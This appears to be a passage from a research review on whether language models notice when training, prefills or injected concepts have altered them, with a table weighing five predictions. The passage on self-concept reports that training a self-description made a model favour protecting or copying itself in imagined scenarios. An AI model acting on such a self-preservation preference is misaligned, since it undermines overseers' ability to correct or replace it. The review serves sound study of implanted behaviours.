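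*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measures how strongly training can shape how a model describes itself, by tracking how likely the model is to produce the stock phrase denying that it has feelings. After training on four trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, the model was very unlikely to produce the phrase. Training on another 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations made the phrase about 200 times more likely.

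*Introspection Adapters* (2026) relies on the same flexibility. It describes a small add-on trained on many models with known implanted behaviours to make each model state its own. Even a perfect add-on would tell a developer what the behaviour is without showing that the model knew where it came from.

In these tests, researchers did not ask the models whether someone had implanted their preferences. A model that calls itself risk-seeking has named the trait, as a person might, but may be unable to identify the recent training that produced it. To test this, researchers could compare two equally risk-seeking models, only one of which had been given extra training to make it so, and ask each whether anyone had recently changed its attitude to risk. If both gave the same answer, it would show that they could report the preference but not its origin.

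There is also little evidence on whether models still endorse an implanted goal after learning where it came from. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* comes closest, though it concerns a model's idea of itself more than any particular goal. Training a self-description into a model could lead it to favour protecting or copying itself, even when the description mentioned no goals or preferences. However, the models only chose between answers in imagined scenarios and could not act on their choices.

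### How the predictions fared

The human cases led to five predictions about edited models. Several need a split verdict because the evidence covers only some kinds of edit.

| Prediction | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Models disown late changes | Supported for prefills, contradicted for swapped words | Some models disown prefills more often than their own text, but claim most of them; models almost never recognise swapped words as tampering |
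| Models own earlier changes and explain them | Supported for single words, untested for goals | With the concept injected beforehand, Claude more often accepted the word and sometimes gave a reason |
| Telling models about possible tampering makes them disown more | Supported for prefills, untested for trained preferences | Warned models disown more prefills |
| Models can notice a change without knowing its source or content | Supported | Wrong guesses of "apple"; injections confused with prompts |
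| Models own lasting changes more than brief ones | Untested | Nobody has matched the two for strength and asked the same question |

Wang and colleagues found that a warning also made models disown more of their own unaltered text, so part of the warning's effect is suggestion, just as suggestion may partly explain the Stanford patient's urge to urinate. Nobody has yet tested whether a warning matters most when a model has little other evidence.

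The firmest finding is that models can notice they have been altered without knowing what was changed. Several teams reached it with different models and methods. It applies to models without special training. After Rivera and Africa's training, the best model named the concept in about three-quarters of the cases where it detected a change.

All of these models are also older than the best systems of late 2026. Lindsey found the strongest effects in the two most capable models he tested, so newer models may detect alterations more often. Among the other models he tested, however, capability did not predict performance well.

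We can't also count the prediction about lasting changes as supported. Models describe trained preferences fairly readily and usually miss injected concepts, but Betley's team asked models what they were like, while Lindsey asked whether someone had interfered with them. A model could answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly about the same preference.
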